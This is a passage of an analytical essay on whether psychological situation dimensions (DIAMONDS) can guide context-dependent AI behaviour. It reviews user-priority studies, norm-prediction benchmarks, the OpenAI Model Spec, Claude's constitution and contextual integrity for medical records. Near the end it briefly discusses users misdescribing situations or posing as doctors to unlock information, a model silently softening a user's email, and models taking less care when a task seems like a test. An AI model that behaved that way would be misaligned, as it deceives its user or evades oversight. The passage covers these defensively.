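The first figure comes from an earlier paper by the same group, which used the same data. Participants' own scores reduced the error by about a quarter. But an assistant can't ask its user for eight scores before every meeting, so the researchers trained further models to estimate the scores from the facts. With these estimates, the improvement disappeared.

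The estimates weren't very accurate. Those for Duty were off by 1.34 points on average, compared with 1.55 for a model that always guessed the average. For Adversity and Deception, the estimates were not significantly better than guessing the average, and results for these dimensions were also poor with phones and tweets.

The experiment also concerns only what users would choose for themselves, which isn't always what an assistant should recommend.

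### Why the computed scores added nothing

Even a perfect method of computing the scores could not have beaten the best use of the facts themselves. Call the recorded facts C, the profile computed from them g(C), and a prediction based on that profile f(g(C)). This prediction is also a function of C, so a model that has the facts could make exactly the same one. Therefore

smallest possible error using C ≤ smallest possible error using g(C)

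Suppose a user has two lunches with the same friend, at the same café and at the friend's invitation. The first is routine, but at the second the friend wants to talk about her divorce. The user gives them priorities of 2 and 6. If the recorded facts are the same for both lunches, the computed profiles are too, so any model must predict the same priority for both and miss by at least 2 on average. The user's own Duty scores, perhaps 2 and 5, would let a model distinguish the lunches. The drop in error from 1.35 to 0.98 probably came largely from such details, which participants knew or felt but the recorded facts left out.

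Some of the improvement may also come from the same person giving both ratings. Someone who has already decided that a meeting matters may rate it high on Duty for that reason.

The way the researchers split the data could also have made the errors too small. They describe a random split and don't mention keeping each participant's meetings together. If the software assigned each meeting separately, a participant with one meeting in the test data almost certainly had others in the training data. The chance that none of the other seven landed there was 0.2⁷, or about 1 in 78,000. The model could therefore have learned participants' habits, such as giving almost every meeting a 6, which it wouldn't know for a new user. A stricter test would keep some participants out of training, as Schoedel and colleagues did with their phone users.

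The inequality concerns the best possible predictions, and real models often fall short of those because they have too few examples. A computed profile might help in that case. If a developer has DIAMONDS scores for 10,000 situations but knows what users wanted in only 100 of them, the software could learn to estimate the scores from all 10,000 and use the 100 to learn only how the eight scores relate to what users wanted. Kola and colleagues had scores and priorities for the same meetings, so their experiment was unlikely to show this advantage.

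A modern language model has already learned a lot about situations from text, so it may not need that help. Writing down a profile could still lead it to use clues in a message that it would otherwise overlook. For example, if a user writes "my manager wants a quick chat", scoring Adversity might prompt the model to infer that the user could be worried about losing their job.

A profile could also be useful for checking a model's work, even if it doesn't improve predictions. Suppose an assistant advises a user to skip a family dinner and its record shows a Duty score of 1. The user can correct the score by replying that she promised her mother she would come. The design in *Towards Social Situation Awareness in Support Agents* includes a feedback module for such corrections, although how the software should update itself afterwards remains an open question. A developer could also search thousands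 of bad replies for a common mistake, such as Adversity scores that are too low. But these checks work only if the scores influence the replies, and a language model might record an Adversity score of 6 and still make a joke.

When the user has the missing information, the simplest remedy is to ask for it. Duty, Intellect, pOsitivity and Negativity contributed most to the priority predictions, so an assistant might get much of the benefit from one or two questions, such as "Is anyone counting on you to be there?" Asking the widower what tone he wants for the eulogy would likewise help more than estimating his sadness more accurately.

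### Explanations people like

Kola and colleagues also tested whether DIAMONDS could help software explain its advice. They showed 290 people pairs of meetings planned by Alice, a fictional user, along with the assistant's suggestion. In one pair, Alice could exchange news with a colleague or help another colleague solve a problem, and the assistant recommended the second meeting. The study used two explanations for this recommendation, one that meetings where people give help usually take priority and the other that meetings with more duty usually do.

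In the first part of the study, each of 100 people saw only one kind of explanation. A control group got irrelevant ones, such as "because it is spring". Among people who agreed with the assistant's choice, about 70% approved of the explanations, whether these used facts or DIAMONDS dimensions. Nearly everyone disliked the irrelevant ones, so the content of the explanation mattered.

Among those who disagreed with the choice, 40% found the DIAMONDS explanation convincing, compared with 22% for the factual one. People disagreed in only 27% of cases, or roughly 35 in each group, so the gap is six or seven answers.

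The other 190 people compared the two kinds of explanation directly. When the meetings differed in duty, 57% found the DIAMONDS explanation more satisfying and 36% preferred the factual one. When the meetings differed in negativity, 27% preferred the DIAMONDS explanation and 59% the factual one. In that case, the DIAMONDS explanation was that the other meeting could be stressful, while the factual one was that Alice got on better with the person she would be meeting. Kola and colleagues suspect that people dislike negative wording. That's plausible, but there were only two pairs of meetings for each dimension, so the details of those pairs could also explain the difference.

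The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, guided by their statistical models, so the study tests whether people like such explanations. A real assistant could produce a satisfying explanation unrelated to how it reached its decision. Participants also gave their own reasons for choosing a meeting. In 12% of cases, they mentioned timing, for example that one meeting was more urgent or harder to reschedule, which no DIAMONDS dimension measures directly.

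### Predicting norms without a taxonomy

Language models make it possible to skip situation dimensions. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) gave four models the 555 situated behaviours from the 2023 American rating study, such as crying on a bus. They asked each model to estimate the average rating, from 0 to 9, that people in the United States would give. They asked each model every question five times and averaged the answers. The prompt contained no situation profile and no sample ratings.

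| Model | R² | Mean absolute error | Share of participants the model beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | .89 | 0.68 | 100% |
| GPT-5 | .91 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | between .82 and .91 | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | .82 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

Newer models have since overtaken all four. The R² values here are squared correlations, so GPT-5 could have the highest one by ordering the behaviours better, even though its average error was larger than GPT-4.5's.

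Average differences between behaviours explain part of these high values, but the models must also have predicted much of the interaction between behaviour and situation. If behaviour, situation and interaction each accounted for a third of the variance, a model that predicted the first two perfectly and the third not at all would reach an R² of only .67. To reach .91, GPT-5 would have to explain at least .24 ÷ .33, or about 73%, of the interaction. This is a rough estimate because the real proportions are uncertain. Strimling and colleagues could settle the question by calculating R² for the interaction separately.

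The American ratings are public, so they may have been in the models' training data. But the models made some very large errors, which would be odd if they were only reproducing memorized ratings. For example, GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room 3.0, while the participants rated it 7.7.

The comparison with individual participants favours the models, because the models predicted the average rating while each participant gave their own opinion. If half the raters give kissing at the cinema a 3 and the other half give it a 7, the average is 5. A model that answers 5 is exactly right, and every rater who answers honestly is off by two points. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are largely reporting what they think the shared norm is. That is probably true for belching in church, but less so for behaviour people disagree about. As they acknowledge,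 a fairer test would also ask people to predict the average. The models' R² values are impressive and don't depend on this comparison.

### Errors that several models share

When one model rated a behaviour too high or too low, the others tended to err in the same direction, with correlations between the models' errors ranging from .29 to .60. Noise in the human averages explains only a small part of this. It affects every model's errors alike, but the typical standard error of those averages was 0.32 points, which by itself would produce a correlation of only about .1.

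These shared errors limit how much a developer can gain by combining models. If four models made independent errors of equal size, averaging their predictions would cut the average squared error to a quarter of a single model's. With the average correlation of .49 found here, it would fall only to (1 + 3 × .49) ÷ 4, or about 62%. Using one model to check another's judgments of what is appropriate would have the same weakness.

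Some of the shared errors seem to come from misinterpreting a behaviour in its setting. Participants rated mumbling at the cinema 4.0, but all four models rated it between 1.0 and 1.9. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the word "mumble" usually sounds negative, although mumbling is the considerate way to talk at the cinema. Three of the models also rated reading in church much too low, perhaps because their ratings reflected reading a novel, while participants thought of hymns and scripture. All four models rated kissing at the cinema too high, and the researchers suspect the influence of romantic scenes in films and books.

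A situation profile probably wouldn't correct these errors. A cinema's scores on Duty or Sociality don't explain why mumbling is better there than talking aloud. A sentence about who else is present and what they want to hear would probably help more.

The study covers only American norms, and Strimling and colleagues warn that the models may be less accurate about culturally distant societies. Societies agree more about how behaviours rank in appropriateness than about how strict to be, so researchers who extend the test to other countries should report the average error as well as the correlation. The ratings that Eriksson and colleagues collected in 90 societies would be a natural standard for comparison.

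### NormBank: roles and settings instead of dimensions

"Reading in church" is ambiguous because it doesn't say who is reading or what. An earlier project, *NORMBANK* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), tried to remove such ambiguity by recording the details of each situation. It contains about 155,000 norms, each of which states that a behaviour is expected, okay or unexpected under certain conditions. These conditions are mostly situation cues, and can include the setting, the person's role, attributes such as age, and features of the environment such as the time of day or the country.

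The researchers started with a behaviour and asked American crowdworkers to invent conditions that would make it expected, okay or unexpected. In a café, for instance, drinking coffee is normal for a customer but not for a barista at work. This method finds combinations that simple rules would miss. It's usually fine to drink soda while working, and usually fine for a waiter to drink soda, but a waiter shouldn't do so while working.

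DIAMONDS could handle the waiter fairly well, since his situation involves more Duty than a customer's. It would have more trouble with spitting at the dentist's, where a patient in the chair may have to spit but a patient checking in at the desk should not. Duty and Negativity don't explain this difference, so a model needs information about what happens in a dentist's chair.

The disadvantage of NormBank is that it will lack most combinations of attributes and environmental conditions, however many norms the researchers add. It has 129 settings with an average of about 113 behaviours each, and about 11 norms for each behaviour in each setting. But there are 982 attributes and conditions, which form about 480,000 possible pairs. Ziems and colleagues accept that a complete list is impossible, and they trained language models to extend the collection to new cases.

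The quality of the entries also varies. When other people checked a sample, they considered about 73% of the entries real norms, and a majority judged only about half fully correct. Some disagreements came from differences in knowledge. One crowdworker wrote that Cambodians honour their ancestors at Cambodian New Year, and another who didn't know the custom marked this as unexpected.

A more basic problem for specification writers is that the labels combine what people usually do with what they approve of. Ziems and colleagues define "expected" as either required by duty or very likely, and "unexpected" as either forbidden or very unlikely. Wearing a top hat in a café and hitting the barista would both count as unexpected, although the first is only rare and the second is wrong. A model that learned from these labels might treat harmless but unusual behaviour as misconduct.

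### Using DIAMONDS to vary test scenarios

Situation dimensions can also help developers avoid repeatedly testing a model on the same kind of situation. The experts who planned the 64 scenarios in HEART-Bench used DIAMONDS for this purpose. Two psychologists then scored every scenario from 1 to 7 on each dimension and reconsidered any scores more than a point apart. The table groups the scores that Peng and colleagues report.

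| Dimension | Low (1–3) | Middle (4) | High (5–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 30 | 5 | 29 |
| Intellect | 22 | 21 | 21 |
| Adversity | 22 | 6 | 36 |
| Mating | 56 | 1 | 7 |
| pOsitivity | 54 | 6 | 4 |
| Negativity | 1 | 1 | 62 |
| Deception | 26 | 10 | 28 |
| Sociality | 21 | 14 | 29 |

Scores for Duty, Intellect, Deception and Sociality are well spread, but 62 of the 64 scenarios are high in Negativity and only four are high in pOsitivity. The researchers intended this, because many of the scenarios centre on conflict or adversity. A model that was much too solemn on happy occasions could still do well on such a test. The scores make this gap easy to see, and a developer with a different purpose could fill it by adding cheerful scenarios.

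Scoring every scenario on all eight dimensions reveals overlaps that a single label would miss. In the scenario that represents Adversity, for example, a pupil is about to present a group project when a classmate admits to leaving the group's model of the solar system on a bus and begs the pupil to blame the cleaners. The pupil is under threat but must also decide whether to lie, so the scenario involves Deception too.

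The benchmark doesn't test whether DIAMONDS improves a model's decisions, because Peng and colleagues gave the models the text of each scenario without its DIAMONDS scores. The correct answer was the one that suited a particular character, even if it was rude or selfish, and the researchers stress that it isn't a judgement about how people should act. On 150 of the questions, people chose the correct answer 81% of the time and the best model 64% of the time. This gap reflects how well they inferred a character's personality from the character's memories.

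*HumanLLM* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used DIAMONDS on a much larger scale to create training data for AI characters. The researchers combined 244 psychological patterns, such as shyness or overconfidence, and had language models write three scenarios for each combination. Two each emphasised a randomly chosen DIAMONDS dimension, and the third emphasised none. With about 3,849 combinations, that should give roughly 960 scenarios for each dimension, a more even spread than in HEART-Bench. But an instruction to emphasise pOsitivity doesn't guarantee a cheerful scenario, so having people score a sample would still be useful.

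Training on these data improved a small model's score for expressing several patterns at once from 54% to 70%. The researchers compared models trained with and without the whole dataset, so the improvement can't be credited to DIAMONDS specifically. Researchers could use the three versions of each combination for a better experiment, training one model on the scenarios with an emphasised dimension and another on an equal number without one, then comparing the two on new situations.

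Some of the HumanLLM data would be unsuitable for training an assistant. In one Adversity scenario, an engineering manager whose product has failed dismisses a colleague's evidence and blames the marketing team. Psychologists judged this highly realistic. Wang and colleagues recommend additional safety measures for products that use their models.

A third benchmark from 2026, *PTCBENCH*, mentions DIAMONDS but doesn't use it to choose or score its situations. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) told models to imagine themselves in six places, such as a bar or a workplace, and six life events, such as marriage or losing a job, and to complete a personality questionnaire for each. When GPT-4o-mini imagined a divorce, its extraversion score fell by about 10 points and its neuroticism score rose by about 12, on scales that go up to 60.

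These are situation classes, and we can't tell from a class alone which of its qualities caused the change. If Negativity caused it, a bereavement should have a similar effect, but if the loss of a partner caused it, a failed exam should not. DIAMONDS scores could help separate such explanations, although 12 contexts are too few to estimate the effects of eight dimensions. The questionnaire also measures how a model describes itself when told it has been through a divorce, which may have little to do with how it treats a user who has.

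### Whether a profile improves a model's conduct

Kola and colleagues used DIAMONDS to predict users' priorities, while HEART-Bench and HumanLLM used it to produce scenarios. None of the three tested whether a language model behaves better when it has a situation profile. The accurate predictions of American norms don't show whether it does either, because a model may correctly predict that a joke is inappropriate and make it anyway.

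A direct experiment would need several hundred requests for which the right reply depends on the context, and a developer who had decided in advance what a good reply would be. The same model would answer every request under five conditions:

- with the request alone
- after describing the situation in its own words
- after writing a DIAMONDS profile of the situation
- with a profile supplied by the user
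- with a profile that belongs to a different request

Raters who didn't know the condition would judge how well each reply matched the developer's intention. The profile from a different request serves as a control, as "because it is spring" did in the study of explanations. If the model did just as well with the wrong profile as with the right one, the scores in the profile would be useless.

The user's profile should help most, since only it can add information about the situation. A profile written by the model could help by directing the model's attention, but so could a description in ordinary words. If those two conditions produced equally good replies, a developer could leave out the eight dimensions and tell the model to think about the situation before answering.

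## What a specification built on situation dimensions would look like

AI companies already publish documents that make a model's behaviour depend on context, and they wrote them without DIAMONDS or any other psychological taxonomy. Comparing the contextual features in those documents with the eight DIAMONDS dimensions gives a first idea of how much a specification built on dimensions would cover.

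OpenAI's current Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026, has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, supporting human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes following relevant social and professional norms.

A new part of the Spec covers earlier conversations, stored memories, files and tool results. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article, lists the new part's main principles. A model should weigh the benefit of using such information against the risk that it is out of date, misread or unsuitable for the audience. It should also keep what users have told it separate from what it has inferred. An inferred preference never overrides an explicit instruction of the same or higher rank.

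OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list the ranks, from highest to lowest, as Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline. No conversation can override a root rule, whereas a guideline is a weak default that even an implied wish can override. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the previous one and found this order essentially unchanged.

Mowshowitz also contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude. But the constitution discusses context at length too. Askell and colleagues want Claude to consider which product it is running in, what the operator (the company that built the product) has instructed, and who is probably writing. Claude usually can't verify a user's identity, so they suggest that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and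 choose the response that would be best across all of them.

The table compares the main features of context in the two documents with DIAMONDS. The OpenAI column includes additions the company announced between September 2025 and August 2026.

| Feature of context | OpenAI's Model Spec | Claude's constitution | Nearest DIAMONDS dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | The application a developer has built | The product, and whether an operator has given any instructions | None |
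| Authority | Five ranks of instruction | Different levels of trust for Anthropic, operators and users | None |
| Likely user | Separate principles for ages 13 to 17 | Everyone who might plausibly send the message | None |
| User's state | Signs of distress, mania or delusion | The user's long-term well-being | Negativity, in part |
| Stakes | Cost and sensitivity of an action | Severity, reversibility and breadth of a harm | Adversity and Negativity, loosely |
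| Intent | Harmful instructions and manipulation by third parties | Signs of harmful intent in the conversation | Deception, in part |
| Audience | Who will read the text | Interests of people outside the conversation | None |
| Social setting | Social and professional norms | What a conscientious professional would do | Duty and Sociality, in part |

Half of these features have no counterpart in DIAMONDS, and the other half match only loosely. Adversity and Negativity, for example, measure threat and bad feeling, so they miss stakes that nobody has noticed. A user who cheerfully tells an AI agent to delete an old folder may be about to lose the only copy of her accounts, but the situation would score low on both dimensions.

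The mismatch makes sense because the companies mostly needed to decide what a model may do and for whom, while psychologists wanted to know what a situation is like for the person in it. What a situation is like matters more for how a model replies than for what it may do. In October OpenAI removed most of its detailed guidance on style, and KIberblick reports that style should now depend more on users' preferences. A specification built on dimensions would partly fill that gap, since many users never state a preference.

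### Norms that belong to communities

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) gives an account of where norms come from that poses a problem for any fixed list of dimensions. The researchers, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, want AI models to behave appropriately even in rare and peculiar settings.

Their account starts with conventions, patterns of behaviour that people repeat because of precedent. Some of these patterns consist of showing approval or disapproval, which Leibo and colleagues call sanctioning, such as a frown, a thank-you or a ban from an online forum. A behaviour is a norm if people throughout a large group conventionally approve of it, or conventionally disapprove of its opposite. If regulars on a comedy forum laugh at cruel jokes, and a moderator on a company's support forum deletes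 them, the two forums have different norms about cruel jokes.

People then apply what they have learned by a process that Leibo and colleagues call predictive pattern completion and compare to the way a language model continues a text. Someone who walks into a quiet chapel does what usually comes next in a scene like that, without calculating the consequences of talking.

On this account norms are partly arbitrary, which is the biggest problem for a fixed list of dimensions. Imagine two online groups for widowed people. Members of one swear and make dark jokes about their dead spouses, which newcomers find a relief, while members of the other would find this unbearable. Both groups might score 6 for Negativity and 6 for Sociality, and nothing about grief or friendliness explains why their customs differ. Any formula that gives a single verdict on dark jokes for that profile would be wrong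 about one of the groups.

A developer could respond by giving each community its own weights. With eight weights and a baseline for each behaviour, 20 behaviours would require 180 numbers per community. The developer could estimate these from members' approval and disapproval of a model's replies. The theory therefore rules out a single set of weights for everyone, but it leaves open whether the same eight dimensions could work for every community.

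Even community weights would leave gaps, because what is appropriate among friends and family depends on the history of the particular people. Leibo and colleagues mention friends who take turns paying for dinner. The dinner's scores on the situation dimensions would not show whose turn it is.

They also argue against one standard for all AI models, because trying to please every audience produces a bland "lowest common denominator" like a corporate customer service representative. They would prefer many different AIs that communities can customise. Anthropic already allows some variety, since Askell and colleagues note that certain models for specialised uses don't fully fit the constitution.

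Norms are only partly arbitrary, however. The surveys of everyday behaviour found that societies largely agree on which acts suit a funeral better than others, which would be surprising if norms were mostly accidents of local history. The norm about dark humour among the bereaved is probably more arbitrary than the one against shouting in a library.

Learning from approval also has a serious disadvantage. As Leibo and colleagues acknowledge, what a community finds appropriate may be unfair. They cite research showing that women are more likely than men to volunteer for unrewarding tasks, to be asked to do them, and to accept. A workplace assistant that learned from its users' reactions who should take the minutes might keep choosing women because that would meet the least resistance. Somebody would have to overrule the norm, and neither the community's approval nor a situation profile would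 give them a reason to do so.

### A small worked specification

A short example shows what the dimensions could do in practice. It covers a comedy-writing tool, a bereavement service and a workplace assistant, and sets three aspects of a model's manner from 0 to 10:

- humour, or how readily the model volunteers jokes
- directness, or how quickly and plainly it raises unwelcome points
- initiative, or how much it offers beyond what the user asked for

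All the numbers are illustrative. In a real specification, people would rate the situations and the developer would test the weights. Each aspect of manner has its own formula, and results below 0 or above 10 count as 0 or 10:

humour = 5 + (pOsitivity − 4) − (Negativity − 4) − (Duty − 4)

directness = 5 + (Duty − 4) − (Negativity − 4)

initiative = 3 + (Duty − 4) − (Deception − 4)

| | Comedy tool | Bereavement service | Workplace assistant |
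|---|---|---|---|
| Duty (1–7) | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Intellect | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Adversity | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Mating | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| pOsitivity | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Negativity | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Deception | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Sociality | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| **Humour (0–10)** | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| **Directness** | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| **Initiative** | 5 | 4 | 6 |

For the workplace assistant, humour is 5 + 0 + 1 − 2 = 4, so the assistant might make an occasional light remark. Its directness is 8, so it opens with the error in a budget instead of praising the layout first. The comedy tool tells a writer plainly that the second joke doesn't work. On the bereavement service, a directness of 1 affects how the model leads up to bad news but shouldn't affect whether it gives the news, because a user about to miss a legal deadline for registering a death needs to know.

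The specification therefore needs fixed rules as well as formulas. Honesty doesn't vary with the scores, and explicit instructions override them. OpenAI uses the request "roast me" as an example of how a user can override a default, and a user who sends it to the workplace assistant should get a more humorous reply than the humour score of 4 allows.

The widower's eulogy shows why this priority matters. Suppose the funeral is tomorrow, so his request scores 6 for Duty, along with 4 for pOsitivity and 6 for Negativity. Humour is then 5 + 0 − 2 − 2 = 1, and a model that applied the formula to the eulogy would write a solemn one, which he didn't want. His instruction should set the tone of the eulogy, while the score can still guide the model's own remarks to him, since he hasn't specified their tone.

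Initiative also needs a limit. Under a principle that OpenAI added in September 2025, a model may act only within a scope the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, including which actions it may take and what they may cost. An initiative score of 6 might lead the workplace assistant to offer a draft follow-up email, but no score would authorise it to book a flight.

In one of the Spec's examples, reported by KIberblick, an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user if the payee's bank details have changed. The initiative formula could imitate this if the changed details raised Deception from 3 to 7, which would lower initiative from 6 to 2. But software has been bad at estimating Deception, whereas any program can detect a changed account number. A rule that refers directly to this situation cue would be simpler and much safer.

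### Four uses for the dimensions

The worked specification uses dimensions to adjust manner by degrees, which is probably their best use while a model is running. Errors in manner tend to be small. If a model overestimates Negativity by one point, humour falls by one point out of ten and the reply is slightly more serious. But manner is not always trivial. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI deleted, as part of its style guidance, passages about loving humanity and being curious, which he thinks concern much more than style.

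Dimensions work less well as conditions for yes-or-no rules. Take the rule "don't volunteer jokes if Negativity is 5 or more", and suppose that a model's estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one point. The model would score a situation with a true Negativity of 4.5 at 5 or more about 31% of the time. Two users in the same situation could therefore get opposite treatment because of estimation error alone. That might be tolerable for jokes but not for access to somebody's records.

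Developers can also use the dimensions to choose test cases, as HEART-Bench did. People can rate these cases carefully in advance, so the model never has to estimate a score while running. Better test cases seem to be needed. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the October Spec is that many of its added examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in hard cases.

One example from the Spec may have this problem. A user has told the model about her pregnancy in an earlier conversation, and now asks for a message to her colleagues about changing the restaurant. Loupia (2026) reports in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* that the message must not reveal the pregnancy. Hardly anyone would disagree, but the case would be harder if the colleagues had booked a sushi restaurant and wanted a reason for the change. "For health reasons" might give her away, and an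 invented allergy would be a lie. A range of DIAMONDS scores would help a developer vary the mood and pressure in such cases, but the developer would still have to think of making the colleagues ask for a reason.

The fourth use is explaining a reply to the user. KIberblick reports that a model should answer questions about how it used context completely and correctly. "I left out jokes because this sounded like a sad occasion" is easy to understand, but the explanation meets that standard only if the formula really set the tone.

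### Two questions about medication

A nurse asks a hospital pharmacy's AI assistant which medicines a patient is taking, because she is about to give him a new one. A manager asks a company's AI HR assistant which medicines an employee is taking, because he is about to put her on night shifts. Both assistants have the information. Normally, the nurse should get the list and the manager shouldn't.

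The two situations could easily have the same profile. Each involves a task that needs doing (Duty 6) and some thought (Intellect 4). Neither is threatening (Adversity 2), romantic (Mating 1), apparently dishonest (Deception 2), sociable (Sociality 3), or especially pleasant or unpleasant (pOsitivity 3, Negativity 3). An AI following a rule that depends only on the profile has to give both people the same answer, so it either withholds information the nurse needs or reveals the employee's illness to her boss. As with the biopsy and the minute's silence, changing the weights can't help.

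The manager's request may deserve a higher Adversity score than the nurse's, because the employee could lose her job, but this would separate the two cases for the wrong reason. Suppose the manager is kind and only wants to avoid making a sick woman work at night, while the nurse is in the middle of a furious argument with a doctor. The nurse's situation now has the higher Adversity score, so an AI following a rule to withhold information when Adversity is high would refuse the nurse and help the manager. Yet the nurse needs the list as much as before, and the manager is still not entitled to it.

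Small changes to the facts can also reverse the right answer while leaving the profile almost unchanged. If the nurse is looking up a neighbour who isn't her patient, the assistant should refuse. If the employee has asked her manager to arrange a fridge for her insulin and agreed that the assistant may discuss it, the assistant can tell the manager what the fridge needs to hold, but still not what else she takes. These answers depend on people's roles, consent, and where the information came from and is going, none of which DIAMONDS measures.

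CAPTION wouldn't distinguish the two requests any better, since both are about equally complex, routine, useful and unfunny. The medication cases are a more serious problem than the customs of the two widows' groups, because they occur within a single society whose members mostly agree on the answers.

### Who may pass what to whom

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher who studies information technology, developed a theory called *contextual integrity* in the early 2000s that deals with this kind of case. It holds that people share information under the norms of a particular context, such as medicine or employment, and that a later use of it respects their privacy if it fits those norms. The theory describes a flow of information by five parameters.

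| | Nurse's request | Manager's request |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the information is about | The patient | The employee |
| Sender | Pharmacy assistant | Personnel assistant |
| Recipient | Nurse treating the patient | The employee's manager |
| Type of information | Current medicines | Current medicines |
| Terms of the flow | For use in treatment | Given to the company for a health insurance claim |

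Nissenbaum calls the last parameter the transmission principle. It can include consent, confidentiality or a legal duty to report. As the table shows, the answers differ because the patient gave the information so that people treating him could use it, while the employee gave hers for a purpose unrelated to shifts. The curious nurse's request also differs from the legitimate one, because she isn't treating the neighbour.

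In this theory, a departure from established norms is a warning sign but isn't always wrong. Nissenbaum would then ask whether the new flow of information serves the purposes of the context. For instance, when hospitals first let pharmacists see a patient's records from other hospitals, the new flow helped pharmacists catch dangerous combinations of drugs.

According to KIberblick, OpenAI's October Spec requires "contextual integrity", because something that suits a private reply to the user may be out of place in an email or a shared document. In the restaurant example, the user is both the source and the subject of the information, and only the recipient has changed. A DIAMONDS profile of a friendly message about dinner does not show the problem.

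The five parameters of contextual integrity describe an information flow but don't determine whether it is acceptable, so someone still has to supply the norms. Ten options for each parameter would produce 100,000 possible flows, the kind of list that situation dimensions were meant to avoid, although a capable model can fill in many of the norms from general knowledge about hospitals and offices. The theory also applies only to information, so it can explain why the message must not mention the pregnancy, but not whether the message should contain a joke.

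The most reliable way to protect medical records is to deny the model access to them rather than rely on its judgement. If a company's personnel assistant has no access to insurance claims, it can't reveal them, even if it misjudges the situation or a clever user tries to extract them. KIberblick similarly advises teams that use ChatGPT's memory to decide for themselves what belongs in it and to keep other people's personal data out.

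*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) starts with relationships instead of information, and argues that how an AI should behave depends on its social role, such as tutor, assistant or therapist. People expect different relationships to serve different functions, namely care, transaction, hierarchy and mating. For example, a boss may give an employee orders, but not vice versa.

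This approach covers much more than privacy. It can explain why a tutor should let a pupil struggle with a problem that an office assistant should solve, even though both situations might score high on Duty and Intellect. It also gives a sensible first answer about medication, because nurses have a relationship of care with their patients, while managers have one of hierarchy and transaction with their staff.

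But two people can have more than one relationship. Suppose a ward manager is treating a nurse from her own ward who has fallen ill. The manager needs the nurse's list of medicines to treat her, but should not use it as her boss when drawing up next month's rota. Knowing that their relationship includes both care and hierarchy doesn't settle whether the assistant should show the list. Contextual integrity handles this better because under it the answer depends on the capacity in which the recipient is receiving the information, and on what terms. The relationship would be more helpful for deciding how bluntly the assistant should speak to the manager.

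A developer who wants to keep using dimensions might add some from the Situational Interdependence Scale, such as power. But the manager has a lot of power over the employee, and so does the nurse over her patient, so both situations might score 6.

Conflict of interests, another dimension of that scale, would do better in typical cases, where the nurse might score 2 and the manager 5. But the kind manager's interests hardly conflict with the employee's, and he still isn't entitled to the list. A patient who hides his use of painkillers may be in sharp conflict with the nurse, yet the nurse has an especially good reason to check.

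In *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments* (2021), Earp, McLoughlin and other researchers found that expectations about relationships were better than a model based on interdependence at predicting how wrong Americans considered various acts. Their study wasn't about disclosure or AI, so it doesn't settle whether the same is true for assistants.

Power is still worth adding as an indicator of how much damage a mistake could do. A tenant whose landlord learns of her debts is in more trouble than a landlord whose tenant learns of his. An assistant could demand stronger proof of consent when the user has power over the third party, but it would have to score power between those two people rather than between the user and the assistant.

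### Whose view counts, and what if it is false

Even for manner, a specification has to say whose perception of the situation the scores represent. Suppose a manager asks the workplace assistant for a two-line message cancelling a colleague's leave. The request is routine for the manager, who would give it an Adversity score of 1, but the colleague has paid for a holiday and might give the cancellation a 6. The assistant can be brisk with the manager, but the message should take account of how the colleague will read it. A workable rule is to use the perception of whoever will read the text.

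The user may also see the situation differently the next morning. The October Spec discusses someone who wants to send an angry email and might regret it. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, a model can raise this possibility and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision the user has already made. A model would break this rule if it scored the situation as a calmer version of the user would see it, then wrote a milder email without telling the user.

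Users may also misdescribe their situation on purpose. This is a serious problem if the description can unlock information or actions, since people would soon learn which words produce the right profile. For example, calling a message that impersonates a bank "just a friendly prank" would raise the situation's pOsitivity and lower its Adversity. If the description affects only the model's manner, misdescription matters little, because someone who pretends to be at a party gets unwanted jokes but harms nobody else.

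Askell and colleagues similarly recommend more scrutiny for requests to unlock a behaviour than for requests to be more careful. They would give more latitude on maximum doses of a medicine when there is good evidence that the person asking is a doctor, while remembering that people sometimes pose as doctors to get round a model's limits.

The pharmacy assistant can apply their idea of imagining everyone who might send a message. Suppose 1,000 people write that they are nurses and ask for a named patient's medicines. If 980 are telling the truth, believing everyone would still reveal 20 patients' medicines to an ex-partner, an employer or a nosy relative. Making everyone log in with a hospital account might take the 980 nurses five minutes each, or about 82 hours in total. Logging in once per shift would take far less time, and the hospital could provide a faster route for emergencies. A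 Deception score would be a poor substitute for the login, because the 20 impostors would type the same words as the nurses.

OpenAI's October Spec has at least one rule meant to keep a model's reading of its situation from changing what it does. Under this root-level rule, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise, even if the task looks like a test or a simulation. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule covers only side effects. The rule probably exists because a model that took less care whenever a situation seemed unreal could do real damage the first time it was wrong.

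### Why a short list could still be worth having

The best argument for dimensions is that a few of them can cover situations nobody thought of. The worked specification has three baselines and seven weights. These ten numbers assign a manner to every possible profile, and eight dimensions scored from 1 to 7 allow 7⁸ = 5,764,801 profiles. (The three formulas use only four dimensions, so they can tell just 7⁴ = 2,401 of them apart.)

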